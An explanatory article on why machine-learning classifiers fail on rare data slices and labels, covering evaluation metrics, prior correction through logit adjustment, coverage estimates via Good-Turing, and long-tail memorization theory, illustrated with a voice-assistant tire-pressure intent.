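# Why models fail on underrepresented data slices, and how far duplication and heuristic augmentation help

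## What is an underrepresented slice, and how does its failure show?

An underrepresented slice is a part of the data with too few training examples for what people will ask of the model once it is in use. Developers usually train a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, on examples that people have labelled. A few categories typically supply most of those examples while many others supply very few, and the model tends to make more mistakes on the scarce categories. Developers commonly respond by showing the model the same few examples more often, or by making extra ones with hand-written rules. Some newer methods train a second model to write the extra examples.

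A voice assistant sorts each request into an intent, the action the speaker wants. Suppose it handles 149 intents, among them play_music and weather, with 100 example utterances for each, and its developers add tire_pressure for drivers who want to know whether their tires need air. They have only ten utterances for it, such as "Check my car's tire pressure" and "Should I pump my tires". *Neural Data Augmentation via Example Extrapolation* (Lee, Guu and colleagues, 2021) gives both of these examples and notes that developers may add intents regularly while data collection for each new one often lags behind. After launch, a driver asks "Are my tires under-inflated", and the assistant reads out the weather.

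### Slices, rare labels and hidden subgroups

Lee and colleagues pair each input x with its right answer y and call the pair e. A slicing function takes e and returns true or false. The slice is the set of examples in the dataset D for which it returns true:

D_s = {e in D : slice_s(e) = true}

For tire_pressure, the function only checks whether y is tire_pressure. Another function could pick out requests in Spanish, or sentences with a particular construction, and one utterance can belong to several slices at once. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced slices as something engineers specify in code. Its example is a self-driving car that misses cyclists at night. One function separates night from day by pixel intensity, and another calls a ready-made bicycle detector. The paper allows these functions to be noisy, because "a yellow light at dusk" is far easier to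 describe than to program.

A model can do well on a slice that is underrepresented by this definition. An error slice, by contrast, is defined by poor performance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss inside the slice to exceed the population average by a set margin. Rare slices often have high error, but not always. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found that, in a collection of limb X-rays, a model recognized images with metal hardware, which is easy to see on an X-ray, better than abnormal images in general, although hardware had a prevalence of only 11%.

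Tire_pressure is the simplest kind of underrepresented slice, a rare label, which can be found by counting labels. A rare subgroup inside a common label is harder to find because the label's total count looks adequate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture detector that found 98.1% of all fractures in the test set but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. It therefore missed cervical fractures nearly five times as often as fractures overall. Rarity does not fully explain the difference, because the detector found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which were even rarer.

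The same researchers found a more worrying case in a detector of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a chest drain, which is the usual treatment. The detector distinguished sick patients from healthy ones well when a drain was present, but much less well without one. Patients without a drain are the ones who still need the diagnosis. The drain acts as a shortcut, so scarcity only partly explains the failure.

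A slice can also be rare in training but common in use. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) points out that the proportions of subclasses may change between training and evaluation even when those of the classes stay the same. The proportions of labels can change too. The label tire_pressure accounts for 10 of the assistant's 14,910 training utterances, about 0.07%, but in the first cold week of winter it might make up 2% of requests. Errors on the slice would then affect about thirty times as large a share of requests as the training data suggests.

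In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) call for a further distinction between atypical examples and noise. A photograph of a lobster that is hard to see against a cluttered background is atypical but valid, while a crab labelled "lobster" is noise. Both are hard to fit, so a procedure that boosts hard or rare examples without checking them will also boost mislabelled ones.

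The few frequent categories of a dataset are its head, and the many rare ones are its tail. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the larger class divided by the number in the smaller, so for play_music and tire_pressure it is 100/10 = 10. The prior of a category is its probability before seeing the input. Developers usually estimate it from the category's share of the data, which for tire_pressure is 0.07%, a tenth of what an equal split among 150 intents would give.

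The class-conditional distribution describes how inputs vary within one category, such as how many of the drivers who want their tire pressure say "pump", say "air" or mention a warning light. The posterior is the probability of a category given the input, such as the probability that a speaker wants tire_pressure given the words they used. Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior and the class-conditional distribution. A neural classifier typically computes a score for each category, called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A category whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

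### What overall accuracy leaves out

In a simplified example with invented counts, the assistant handles only three intents and is tested on 1,000 new requests, 20 of them about tires.

| Speaker wanted | Chose play_music | Chose weather | Chose tire_pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play_music | 588 | 12 | 0 | 600 |
| weather | 9 | 370 | 1 | 380 |
| tire_pressure | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |

The assistant gets 972 requests right, an accuracy of 97.2%. If it never chose tire_pressure and sent the 15 tire-pressure requests to weather instead, the new feature would not work, but accuracy would drop only to 95.9%.

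In more severe cases, accuracy even ranks a worse model above a better one. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a test set in which 1% of cases are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" scores 99.0%, while a model that finds 80 of the 100 positives scores 94.9%, because it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives.

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of a category's true examples that the model finds. It is 70% (14/20) for tire_pressure and 98% for play_music. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a label that are correct, which is 93% (14/15) for tire_pressure. High precision with low recall means the assistant seldom chooses the label but is mostly right when it does. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.80 for tire_pressure.

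Macro F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, with each category weighted equally however few examples it has. In the table it is 0.92, and it would fall to 0.64 if the assistant stopped choosing tire_pressure, while accuracy would fall by only 1.3 points. Each category affects the average less as the number of categories grows. Among 150 intents, one intent with an F1 of zero lowers macro F1 by less than a point. Researchers who care about rare categories therefore often compute macro F1 on those categories alone. Lee and colleagues' unaugmented classifier had 97.4% accuracy overall and 93.7% on the rare intents, but its macro F1 on the rare intents was only 60.6.

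For subgroups that cut across labels, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it on a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard model reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity faces grouped by hair colour and gender, a standard model reached 94.8% and 41.1%. Both models were at least 99.9% accurate on the training images even in the worst group, so a developer who checked only training data would have missed the problem. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) still finds a large gap for ordinary training on data grouped by race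 and income, with 55% average accuracy and 8% in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy can only be measured once the groups have been defined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used a clustering algorithm to find groups for a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and camera position. Part of the spread among the discovered groups comes from differences in how common the condition is, from 8% to 61%, but recall also varied, from 10% to 98%.

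On one of their groups, the model was 91% accurate, better than its overall 87%, but it found only 15% of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy can mislead within a slice for the same reason it can across the whole dataset, so a slice report should also include recall and precision.

### Ranking metrics

All the measures so far depend on a threshold, the score above which the model applies the label, but ranking metrics don't. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of negatives wrongly flagged) as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. In the pneumothorax study this area was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Average precision is a common summary of the area under the precision-recall curve.

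Rarity affects the ROC area and average precision differently. Baygin and colleagues kept the scores of positives and negatives fixed and lowered the share of positives from 50% to 1%. The ROC area stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. In a similar exercise in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), lowering the share of positives from 50% to 5% cut precision from 94.4% to 47.2%, so more than half the alerts were false.

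Many textbooks and guides conclude from such examples that the precision-recall area is the better measure under imbalance, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls it "often more informative in skewed domains". McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that the ROC area weighs all false positives equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. It weighs false positives at a given threshold by the inverse of the share of inputs scoring above that threshold.

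Selecting models by the area under the precision-recall curve suits someone who will act only on the top few alerts, but not someone who wants every subgroup served, because a subgroup with few positives tends to rank lower. In a simulation with two groups whose positive rates were 5% and 1%, this selection method favoured the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On real datasets, the effect appeared where the groups' positive rates differed strongly, and results were mixed elsewhere.

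For a rare slice, McDermott and colleagues' argument seems stronger, at least when the metric is used to choose between models. But the ROC area also misses some failures. If the assistant scores every utterance two points too low for tire_pressure, the order of the utterances stays the same and so does the area, but recall may fall sharply. Poor recall despite a good ranking therefore suggests a misplaced threshold, while a poor ranking within the slice can't be fixed by moving the threshold.

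### Twenty test examples

A slice that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the test data as well, and the figure of 70% for tire_pressure rests on 20 requests. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With k correct out of n, p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 out of 20 this runs from 48% to 85%. The assistant may be failing every second driver, or only one in seven.

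The more familiar error bar, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), relies on a normal approximation that breaks down in small samples. If the assistant had answered all 20 requests correctly, this error bar would have zero width, as if success were certain, while the Wilson interval would still extend down to 84%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test sets and found that the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and warn against using a whole benchmark's sample size for one of its sub-tasks. The Wilson interval also assumes that cases are independent, but 20 paraphrases from one annotator hold less information than 20 requests from 20 drivers.

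With only 20 test examples, it is hard to tell whether a remedy works. Suppose copying the ten training utterances raises the score from 14 to 16, with two requests gained and none lost. If the remedy did nothing, and each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, both changes would go in the same direction half the time. Measuring a recall near 70% to within five points either way takes about 320 test examples. If the slice makes up 2% of traffic, a developer would have to label about 16,000 random requests to collect them.

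Searching for the worst slice can also mislead, because a small slice can score low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 slices, and each slice has 20 test examples, there is about a 59% chance that at least one slice will show 75% or less. Low accuracy on the worst of several small slices is therefore a reason to collect more test data before redesigning the training.

If the shortfall on tire_pressure is real, it has three possible causes. The model may have learned too low a prior for the intent, given the requests it now receives, which is Lee and colleagues' explanation. The training examples may cover too little, since ten utterances include only a few of the ways drivers talk about their tires. Or the problem may be training dynamics, since frequent intents drive most of the model's updates and it may learn the rare one late or too weakly.

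## How does rarity in training lower the probability of a category at test time?

A classifier learns how common each category is in its training data as well as what its members look like, and both affect the label it assigns. If a category was rare in training, an ambiguous input tends to get a more common label. This is the right policy for accuracy as long as the category stays equally rare, but questions about tires may be far more common among drivers than in the assistant's training data.

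The request "Is the pressure low?" could be about tires or the weather. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 training utterances are about tires, and that this wording appears in 20% of those (20 utterances) and 1% of the other 9,900 (99 utterances). Then 20 of the 119 utterances with this wording, or 17%, are about tires.

Suppose that 10% of requests are about tires once the assistant is in use, and that people phrase their requests as before. Then 290 of every 10,000 requests have this wording, and 200 of those are about tires, so the probability of tires is 69%. The model will still estimate it at 17% and read out the weather.

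### The missing 2.4 logits

Bayes' rule gives the same figures directly. In terms of odds, it reads

P(tires | x) / P(other | x) = [P(x | tires) / P(x | other)] × [P(tires) / P(other)]

The left side is the posterior odds. On the right, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the words x indicate a tire request, and the prior odds measure how common tire requests are. With the training prior, the posterior odds are 20 × 1/99 = 0.20, a probability of 17%. With the prior at test time, they are 20 × 1/9 = 2.2, a probability of 69%.

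Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the prior adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the speaker said. The logs of the two prior odds differ by log(1/9) − log(1/99) = log 11, or about 2.4. In a classifier with two categories, the log odds are the difference between the logits, so the logit for tires is about 2.4 too low relative to the other logit.

The shift is the same for every utterance, but it changes few decisions. The model picks the tire category if the likelihood ratio is above 99 under the training prior, or above 9 under the new prior. The ratio for "Check my car's tire pressure" is probably above both thresholds, and the ratio for "Play some jazz" is below both. Only utterances with ratios between 9 and 99 get a different label, so a low prior mostly causes errors on ambiguous or unusual requests.

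Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gives the model no reason to keep the prior out of its scores. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives tires a probability q for the wording above, its average loss over the 119 training utterances is

−(20/119) log q − (99/119) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 20/119, exactly the 17% from before. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, state the general result: a model that minimizes cross-entropy outputs the posterior of the training data, with the training prior inside it.

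For the 150-intent assistant, the gap is wider than in this example. Its training prior for tire_pressure was 0.07%, but the intent's share in the first cold week of winter was 2%, a difference of 3.4 logits. For tire_pressure to be more probable than not under the training prior, an utterance has to be over 1,490 times as likely under tire_pressure as under the other intents combined, compared with 49 times under that week's share.

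### When the prior is right

The change from 1% to 10% is label shift, in which the proportions of the categories change but the distribution of inputs within each category stays the same. The model's prior is then wrong for the test data. But often a category is as rare in use as it was in training. In that case the figure of 17% is correct, and an assistant that reads out the weather is right five times out of six. Its recall on tires may be poor, but any other policy would lower its accuracy.

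A developer who still finds this unacceptable wants something other than accuracy. Researchers often use the balanced error, which averages the error rates of all categories with equal weight. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best prediction for this measure is the label under which the input is most likely, which is the label an accuracy-maximizing model would choose if all categories were equally common.

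They illustrate this with two round clouds of points on a plane, centred on (1, 1) for a rare category with 5% of the data and on (−1, −1) for the common one. If both clouds have a standard deviation of one in every direction, the best possible rules perform as follows on data with the same 5% share:

| Rule | Accuracy | Rare recall | Rare precision | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 97.6% | 65% | 83% | 0.73 |
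| Lowest balanced error | 92.1% | 92% | 38% | 0.54 |

Both rules use the correct class-conditional distributions, and neither involves a mistake about the prior. The rule that minimizes balanced error finds far more of the rare points, but most of its "rare" labels are wrong and its F1 is lower. So a developer who wants a high macro F1 shouldn't assume that correcting for balanced error will produce it.

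Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, saw the same conflict in photographs of the retina, where blood vessels cover about 14% of the pixels. A full-strength correction raised recall on vessel pixels from 75% to 95% but lowered F1 from 81.2 to 75.0. At a fifth of the strength, recall was 83% and F1 rose to 82.4. The full correction may be too strong partly because their method estimates it with an extra network layer, whose outputs may not be on the same scale as the classifier's logits.

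Macro F1 was also the goal in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), an entry to a competition whose training set had between 5 and 6,472 images per species. The entrants corrected for the prior because they expected very low recall on rare species otherwise. That is a good reason for some correction, but its strength is best tuned on validation data with the metric used to judge the model.

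It is often clearer to state directly how bad each error is. If missing a tire request is c times as bad as wrongly answering one about tires, the assistant should choose tires whenever their probability is above 1/(1 + c). When the two errors are equally bad, this gives the usual threshold of 50%. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 16.7%, just below the 16.8% (20/119) in the example, so the assistant should now answer about tires. Minimizing the balanced error also implies a value of c, which depends only on how rare the category is. In the example with the two clouds, that value is 19, which may not reflect how much worse a missed rare point is than a false alarm.

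### Three forms of prior correction

Post-hoc logit adjustment changes the scores of a finished model. Since the training posterior is proportional to P(x | y) times the training prior, dividing by that prior and multiplying by the target prior gives the posterior for the new data. For logits this means

adjusted score(y) = logit(y) − log P_train(y) + log P_target(y)

In the example, the score for tires rises by log 10, or 2.30, and the score for everything else falls by 0.10. Together, these changes make up the missing 2.4. If the target is a uniform prior, the last term is the same for every category, so the developer can drop it. The adjustment requires no retraining, and the developer can change it again in spring.

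The logit-adjusted loss, also known as Balanced Softmax, applies the correction during training. It adds log P_train(y) to each logit before computing the cross-entropy, and developers leave the term out at test time. The sum of the logit and the added term has to match the training posterior. The added term already supplies the prior, so the logit only needs to learn the evidence from the input. Menon and colleagues expect this loss to give the same solution as post-hoc adjustment when the training problem is convex, meaning it has no misleading local minima. Training a neural network isn't convex, so the results may differ.

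With two categories, lowering the threshold from 50% to 1/12, or 8.3%, leads to the same decisions as adding log 11 to the log odds. Menon and colleagues trace corrections of this kind to 1990s work on binary classifiers. But a lower threshold doesn't change the probability itself, which matters if another part of the system uses it, for example to decide whether to ask "Did you mean your tires?". With 150 intents, a single threshold also can't replace a separate offset for each one.

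Applying two corrections at once removes the prior twice. Menon and colleagues warn against combining the adjusted loss with post-hoc adjustment for this reason. Copying rare examples until the categories are equal also changes the prior the model learns. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested logit adjustment with and without balanced sampling on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with an imbalance ratio of 100. With logit adjustment alone, accuracy was 47.2% overall and 26.1% on the rarest categories. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rarest categories to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most frequent categories fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell to 45.0%.

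### What the correction assumes

All three forms need a target prior, but a rough estimate is enough because only the prior's logarithm enters the score. If a developer labels 1,000 recent requests and finds 20 about tires, the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Either end is within about 0.4 logits of the estimate, which is small compared with the assistant's 3.4-logit shortfall.

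Assuming the wrong target proportions for the test set can lower accuracy. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) tested corrections on ImageNet-LT, a version of the ImageNet photographs with between 5 and 1,280 training images in each of 1,000 categories. When the test set reversed the imbalance, so that the rarest training categories became the most common, Balanced Softmax, which assumes all categories are equally common, reached 39.7% accuracy. The paper's own method, which used the actual test proportions, reached 51.1%. On a balanced test set, where Balanced Softmax's assumption is correct, the method's lead was only 2.4 points, so most of the 11.4-point difference probably comes from using the right proportions.

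The correction also assumes that the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that when it gives inputs a probability of 17%, about 17% of them belong to the category. Suppose a network is overconfident and doubles all its log odds. For "Is the pressure low?" it gives −3.2 instead of −1.6, a probability of 4%. Adding the correction of 2.4 raises this to −0.8, or 31%, so the assistant still reads out the weather. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply the log prior by a tunable strength τ. In this example, τ = 2 would restore the right decision, because it doubles the correction to match the doubled scores.

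Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) found in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* that even models trained with the adjusted loss are poorly calibrated by default. To improve calibration, they used mixup, which trains the model on weighted blends of two examples and their labels. Mixup leaves the overall proportions of the labels unchanged, so the developer still knows which prior to remove.

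Finally, the class-conditional distribution must be the same in training and use. Cold weather may break this condition for tire_pressure, since drivers who see a warning light may say things that nobody said in the training data. The likelihood ratio then changes along with the prior, and a fixed offset can't correct for the change in the ratio.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises a related problem: a model trained on so few examples of a rare category generalizes poorly to new members, which vary widely. This needn't violate the assumption, since the true distributions may match perfectly while the model estimates one of them poorly from ten utterances. In practice the result is much the same, because the correction fixes only the prior, and no change to the prior can repair a likelihood ratio that is bad for lack of coverage.

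### The model's effective prior

The original experiments by Menon and colleagues on four image datasets showed moderate gains. On ImageNet-LT, post-hoc adjustment at τ = 1 lowered the balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7%, and the adjusted loss lowered it to 48.9%. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the two methods lowered the error from 38.7% to 34.0% and 33.6%, respectively. Choosing the best τ made little difference on three of the datasets, but it lowered the error from 22.6% to 19.1% on a ten-category version of CIFAR, where a correction based on label counts was evidently too weak.

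Bhat and colleagues later looked for the reason in the prior the model had learned, which they call its effective prior and compute by averaging its predicted probabilities over the training set. For a network with a separate bias term for each category, the effective prior should equal the label frequencies once training has fully minimized cross-entropy, because the gradient for each bias is the category's average predicted probability minus its share of the labels. A gap between the two therefore suggests that training stopped short of the minimum, or that something else in the procedure, such as a penalty on large weights, pulled the model away from it.

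*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps on seven datasets. Average predictions for frequent categories were too high by 0.5% to 6% of their true share. For rare categories they were too low, by 5% on the least imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, 13% on ImageNet-LT and 72% on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Correcting the 72% shortfall would take roughly 1.3 logits more than the label counts imply, so the model's bias against rare categories was stronger than their rarity alone would explain.

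Correcting for the effective prior improves accuracy, but most of the gain can be had by correcting for label frequencies. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 200, Bhat and colleagues raised accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7% with label frequencies and to 49.6% with the effective prior. Their method also added between 0.2 and 1.7 points to the accuracy of twelve models that other researchers had trained with various remedies for imbalance. They prove that the method is optimal, but only in the sense that its average prediction on the test data matches the target prior. A classifier that ignored its input and always predicted the target proportions would also meet that definition.

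Other methods that go beyond label counts have had similarly small effects. Yavari and Moallem trained extra layers to estimate the prior from the network's internal features. The estimates broadly followed the order of the label frequencies, but were too high for categories whose examples were widely scattered. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, a single extra layer gave 42.5% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for ordinary logit adjustment and 39.1% without correction.

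Zhu and colleagues kept the label counts and varied the strength of the adjusted loss. A strength above 1 gave the best average recall on most datasets, but on ImageNet-LT it raised recall only from 51.1% to 51.6%. On Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, they chose the strength that did best on the test images, so the gain there may be overstated.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, report larger gains on rare categories. They trained networks with Balanced Softmax, then retrained only the final layer on batches with equal numbers of examples from each category. Accuracy on rare categories rose by 5 to 10 points across four datasets, though overall accuracy fell somewhat on ImageNet-LT. They see this as evidence that a bias remains after the first correction. But they kept the Balanced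 Softmax loss when retraining on balanced batches, which, by the algebra above, removes the prior twice. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger correction towards rare categories, which Zhu and colleagues obtained by raising a single number.

A model's effective prior can also be less skewed than the true frequencies. Hong and colleagues studied training data in which each example comes with several candidate labels, only one of them correct. Early in training, while the model was still learning which labels were correct, its predictions were only mildly imbalanced. Correcting for the true frequencies pushed it too far towards rare categories, and it performed worse than with no correction.

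### How much of the gap closes

Zhu and colleagues also report recall before and after post-hoc adjustment, which roughly indicates how much of the failure on rare categories is due to the prior. In these datasets, frequent categories have more than 100 training images each and rare ones fewer than 20.

| Dataset | Frequent, before | Frequent, after | Rare, before | Rare, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
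| iNaturalist | 75.3% | 69.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-LT | 66.0% | 61.4% | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| Places-LT | 38.5% | 36.1% | 3.5% | 17.9% |

The correction closes the gap on iNaturalist. The network already recognized 60% of the rare species' photographs without it, so it must have learned most of what it needed to tell those species apart. On ImageNet-LT, the correction more than triples recall on rare categories but leaves a gap of 33 points, down from 57.

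Their most extreme dataset consists of objects cropped from photographs, in 1,203 categories, some with a single training example. On this dataset, the adjusted loss raised recall from 9.0% to 23.9% for the middle group of categories, but only from 0.3% to 2.4% for the rarest. For most objects in the rarest group, the right label was probably ranked too low for a change of prior to bring it to the top.

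## What does a rare slice lack once its prior has been corrected?

Even after a developer corrects the prior, a rare slice may still have too few distinct examples to show the model how the category varies. Coverage is the share of that variation that the training examples represent.

Suppose drivers ask about tire pressure in 50 ways, all equally common. Some ask whether to add air, some mention a warning light, some say that the car pulls to one side. A random example misses any one of these patterns with probability 49/50, and n independent examples all miss it with probability (49/50)ⁿ. For K equally common patterns, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the average number that appear in n examples as

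K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

Ten examples therefore contain about 9 of the 50 patterns, or 18%. A hundred contain about 43, or 87%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 examples. If a developer copies each of the ten examples ten times, the model trains on 100 utterances that still cover 18% of the patterns.

If the model recognizes only the patterns it has seen, its recall on new requests will also be about 18%. The developer could raise the score for tires until the assistant catches the other patterns too, but the assistant would then send many unfamiliar requests about other subjects to the tire feature.

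Some patterns are more common than others, so it makes sense to weight each by how often drivers use it. Under Zipf's law, the most common pattern is twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third. With 50 patterns, the top one would account for 22% of requests, and ten examples would cover 43% of requests on average, more than if all patterns were equally common. But 100 examples would cover only 86%, slightly less than with equally common patterns, because the rarest patterns take longer to turn up.

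### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

Developers don't know how many patterns there are, so they can't calculate coverage this way. But they can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next request follows a pattern absent from the training examples. Coverage, weighted by frequency, is one minus the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

number of patterns seen exactly once / number of examples

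Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which came up only once, so the estimated missing mass (the total probability of meanings not yet seen) is 3/15, or 20%. The true value is 21%.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) explains why patterns seen once (singletons) are informative about patterns never seen. If one example is removed from the sample and its pattern doesn't appear among the rest, that example would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. Repeating this check for every example gives the share of surprises, and the surprises are exactly the singletons.

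This reasoning requires independent examples, and copies aren't independent. If a developer duplicates the data so that every example appears ten times, removing one copy leaves nine. No pattern occurs only once, so the estimate falls to zero. The table shows the average figures for 50 equally common patterns.

| Training examples | Patterns seen | Good-Turing estimate | True missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
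| 10 real | 9 | 83% | 82% |
| 10 real, each copied ten times | 9 | 0% | 82% |
| 100 real | 43 | 14% | 13% |

A developer who copies examples before setting some aside for validation runs into the same problem. Copies of the validation examples remain in the training set, so validation recall will be much higher than recall on new requests.

In simulations in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), the estimate closely followed the true missing mass, even when all outcomes were equally common, and it varied less as the sample grew. It is crude with only ten examples. In the 50-pattern case, all ten utterances follow different patterns 38% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100% when the true missing mass is 80%. Vipulanandan and colleagues warn about this fragility and propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50%, but their formula leaves an estimate of exactly 100%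 unchanged. Eight or more singletons in ten examples are still a strong sign of poor coverage, though a developer may find the variety reassuring, because more of the utterances would repeat a pattern if they covered most of the category.

The estimate also depends on which utterances count as having the same pattern. If any difference in wording makes a new pattern, nearly every utterance is a singleton and the missing mass is close to 100%. The useful definition groups utterances that the model treats alike.

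### Feldman's long-tail theory

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used singletons to explain why accurate models fit even the odd examples in their training data. He treats each category as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird photographs of different species from different angles, and makes four main assumptions:

- All members of a subpopulation have the same label.
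- The learner doesn't know how common any particular subpopulation is.
- For many subpopulations, the learner can't predict the label well before it has seen an example.
- Once a model has fitted an example, it tends to give the same answer for the rest of that subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling.

If the frequencies have a long tail, a sample of n examples will contain many subpopulations exactly once and miss many others. A singleton may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data, which is worth learning, or from a far rarer one that will probably never come up again. A single example can't reveal which, so the learner has to fit both kinds. Feldman proves that

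error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the sample. This is the simplest version, in which coupling is perfect and the labels are correct.

His numerical example has 50,000 examples, ten classes, and 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17% of new examples therefore come from subpopulations absent from the sample. Guessing among ten classes gets nine-tenths of those wrong, so the best achievable error is about 15%. A model that doesn't fit the singletons loses about another 7 percentage points of accuracy.

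In this example, showing the model the same data more often could recover at most the 7 points, by getting it to fit its singletons. But an overparameterized model, one large enough to fit every training example exactly, has often fitted its singletons already. Recovering the other 15 points requires new examples.

Feldman also compares two groups that each have 5,000 subpopulations. The best achievable error is 1.8% for the group with 50,000 examples and 11.3% for the group with only 10,000. The smaller group's error is higher because its examples cover less of it, not because it is harder in itself. Methods that limit memorization, such as strong regularization or privacy protection, also hurt the smaller group more. In his calculation, such a limit adds 3.5 points to the smaller group's error and 1.5 to the larger group's.

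How much a model loses by not memorizing depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman shows that the loss is negligible when no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, even if the sample contains many singletons. The singletons then come from subpopulations too rare to affect overall error much. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) extends the analysis to diffusion models, which generate images, and likewise finds that they lose little by not memorizing when the frequencies aren't heavy-tailed.

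Feldman extends the argument to noisy labels, where fitting a singleton's label is still the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. Li and colleagues object that the theory doesn't separate atypical examples from noise. This is a minor problem for a slice with ten utterances, because the developer can read all ten and correct any wrong labels.

### Tests and extensions of the theory

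In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They define the memorization of an example as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. Retraining once for each example would take far too much computation, so they trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and compared those trained on a given image with those trained without it.

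On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, accuracy depended strongly on at least one memorized training image, and 1,298 of these depended on only one. The theory predicts such pairs, though they involve only a small part of the test set. They may be more common in slices with ten examples, since ImageNet has hundreds of images in every category.

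Other results make it less clear how much memorization contributes. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet examples by a related score and found that removing the most typical examples hurt accuracy more than removing the most unusual ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured memorization by how well a network could predict random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure didn't correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The paper argues that their score directly measures generalization, and that less memorization and better generalization aren't directly coupled. That would weaken the claim that memorization itself is useful, but not the coverage argument, because if a model gets a test image right only after seeing one particular training image, it will still get that test image wrong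 when the training image is missing.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which any near-optimal learner has to store nearly everything about many of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the label. In one of these tasks, each category fixes the values of some yes-or-no features and leaves the rest to chance. After one example, the learner can't tell which features are fixed. A copy of that example doesn't help, but a second independent example will differ from the first on about half of the irrelevant features and so rule them out, and each further independent example will rule out about half of those that remain.

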